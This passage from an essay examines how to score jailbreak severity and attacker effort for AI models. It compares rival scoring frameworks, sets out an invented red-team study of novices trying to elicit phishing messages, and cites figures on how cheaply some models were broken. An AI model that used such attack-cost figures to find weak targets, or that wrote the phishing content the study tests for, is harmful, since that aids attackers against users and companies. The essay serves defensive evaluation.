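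The Forum reduces this problem by giving capability gain more weight. Tom's Hardware describes capability gain as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores, so a jailbreak that adds little capability can't be rated critical just because it is easy to use. Anthropic's draft has such a limit only when capability gain is zero.

The definition of the top score for capability gain has also changed. Anthropic compares the output with what human experts can do, while the Forum compares the jailbroken model with the same model without safeguards, which a developer can test directly. The top score for ease of deployment now refers explicitly to novices. In its June outline, Anthropic instead gave a high score to a jailbreak that works on the first or second try.

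In the Forum's framework, a zero means that a company can deal with the jailbreak through its ordinary policies, not that the jailbreak is harmless. Whether a jailbreak adds anything depends on whose existing options count as the baseline. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbreak that helps someone flood a website with traffic, which adds little because criminals already sell that service. But a teenager with a free chat account may not know where to buy it, or may not dare to. The operator in Talos's logs who wanted such tools evidently preferred to ask a model.

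### "Robust to jailbreaks", rewritten

A developer might say that a model is "robust to jailbreaks". The statement below makes a comparable claim for a single low level of attacker effort. All of its details are invented.

> This claim covers one person with a free account, $20, four hours, at most 40 attempts, and the 50 jailbreaks most widely shared online. From 2 to 13 March, 60 adults who had never jailbroken a model or worked in computer security attacked version 3.1 of the model through its public app, with the same filters and account bans that customers face. They could search the web but had no automated tools. Each tried to get the model to write phishing messages to ten fictional companies. Together they spent 214 hours and made 1,930 attempts. A participant succeeded if the model wrote at least one complete message that was ready to send. An automated judge read every answer,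 and two security specialists checked the ones it flagged. In a hand-labelled sample, the judge missed 10% of real successes. No participant succeeded. With 95% confidence, fewer than 5.4% of similar people would succeed with this effort. The result does not cover security professionals, automated attacks or jailbreaks published after 13 March.

The 5.4% is calculated from the number of people. If 60 people all fail, the upper bound on the share who would succeed is 4.9%, and dividing by 0.9 to allow for successes the judge missed gives 5.4%. The developer could have used the 1,930 attempts instead and reported an upper bound of about 0.2% per attempt, which sounds much better. But one person's attempts tend to resemble one another, and the claim is about how many people would succeed.

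A bound of 5.4% is not very reassuring for a popular product, because if 10,000 people made the same effort, as many as 540 could succeed. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 330 participants with no successes. That would cost about $33,000, at $20 in fees and $80 in wages each, well below the $95,000 that Anthropic paid out in its first classifier bounty.

The statement is also easy to prove wrong, which is much of its value. Anyone could recruit 60 similar people, give them the same list of jailbreaks and see whether any of the people succeed. No comparable experiment could refute "robust to jailbreaks", because someone defending that claim could always reply that the successful attack was unusually strong.

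A developer could make several safety claims, one for each level of attacker effort, similar to the levels in the Common Criteria. A model might pass at one level but fail against a $1,000 script, and customers could decide which result matters to them.

### Would published figures help attackers?

Some developers may worry that publishing the cost of breaking a model will attract attackers. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) states near the top that two named models broke for under $300, which shows a would-be attacker where to start.

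Publishing attacker effort carries a risk of helping attackers, but the risk is probably small for hosted models. A person with several free accounts can find out which model refuses least in an afternoon, and the price of a jailbreak doesn't reveal how to make one. A safety claim can include every item in the table of what to state without including the prompts, and developers can fix a weakness before the figure is published.

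Keeping the figures private also has drawbacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that even when established organisations send findings to developers, the developers dispute the severity, set their own timetable and don't promise to act. Publishing the figures puts pressure on developers that a confidential email doesn't, and helps businesses choose between models they can't test themselves.

The case for delay is stronger when nobody can repair the weakness, as with an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A figure like the 64% to 100% for GLM-5.3 then stays useful to attackers for as long as copies exist. But it adds little to what they could already expect, because anyone who can run the model can also remove its refusals for a few dollars.

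### Figures that expire

An estimate of attacker effort can go out of date within days. After Amazon's report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, so the earlier result would then have been too pessimistic. A newly published jailbreak can make a result too optimistic just as quickly.

Figures for attacker effort go out of date quickly, so each should come with a date, a version and a statement of what would trigger a new test. Triggers could include a new model version, a change to the filters or a public jailbreak that works on similar models. A claim like "robust to jailbreaks" goes out of date just as quickly, but readers can't tell when it has. Old results still have some value, because repeating the same test on each new version shows whether the safeguards are improving.

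Scripts make such repeats cheap at low effort levels, so a developer might check those continuously and save expert exercises for major releases.

### False precision

The more serious objection is that numbers such as $58 or CJS-3 look more exact than they are. Computer security has long had this problem with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of each software flaw from 0 to 10. For years US government agencies used the scores to decide what to fix first, but Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that the US cybersecurity agency has now replaced that approach. The scores don't account for whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected system. The article cites research finding that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS score alone works no better than choosing at random.

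Jailbreak scores could fail in the same way. The same jailbreak is a minor problem in a customer service chatbot and a serious one in an agent that controls a company's servers, but it would get the same score in both. Resilient Cyber also questions whether companies should maintain the scale by which others judge their products. That concern applies to Anthropic's draft and to the Forum's framework, since the Forum's members make the models that people jailbreak.

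Estimates of effort are less exposed to this criticism than severity scores, because testers can count hours and attempts. But it is still easy to exaggerate their precision. A jailbreak that took one red-teamer six hours might have taken someone else two or twenty, and the number of successful attacks that a safety case predicts depends on guesses about how patient criminals are. Developers should therefore give ranges, round heavily, and publish the raw counts so that others can make their own estimates. Saying that a jailbreak takes "hours, not weeks" for an expert and "minutes" for anyone who copies it is far more informative than saying "robust", and may be as precise as the evidence allows.
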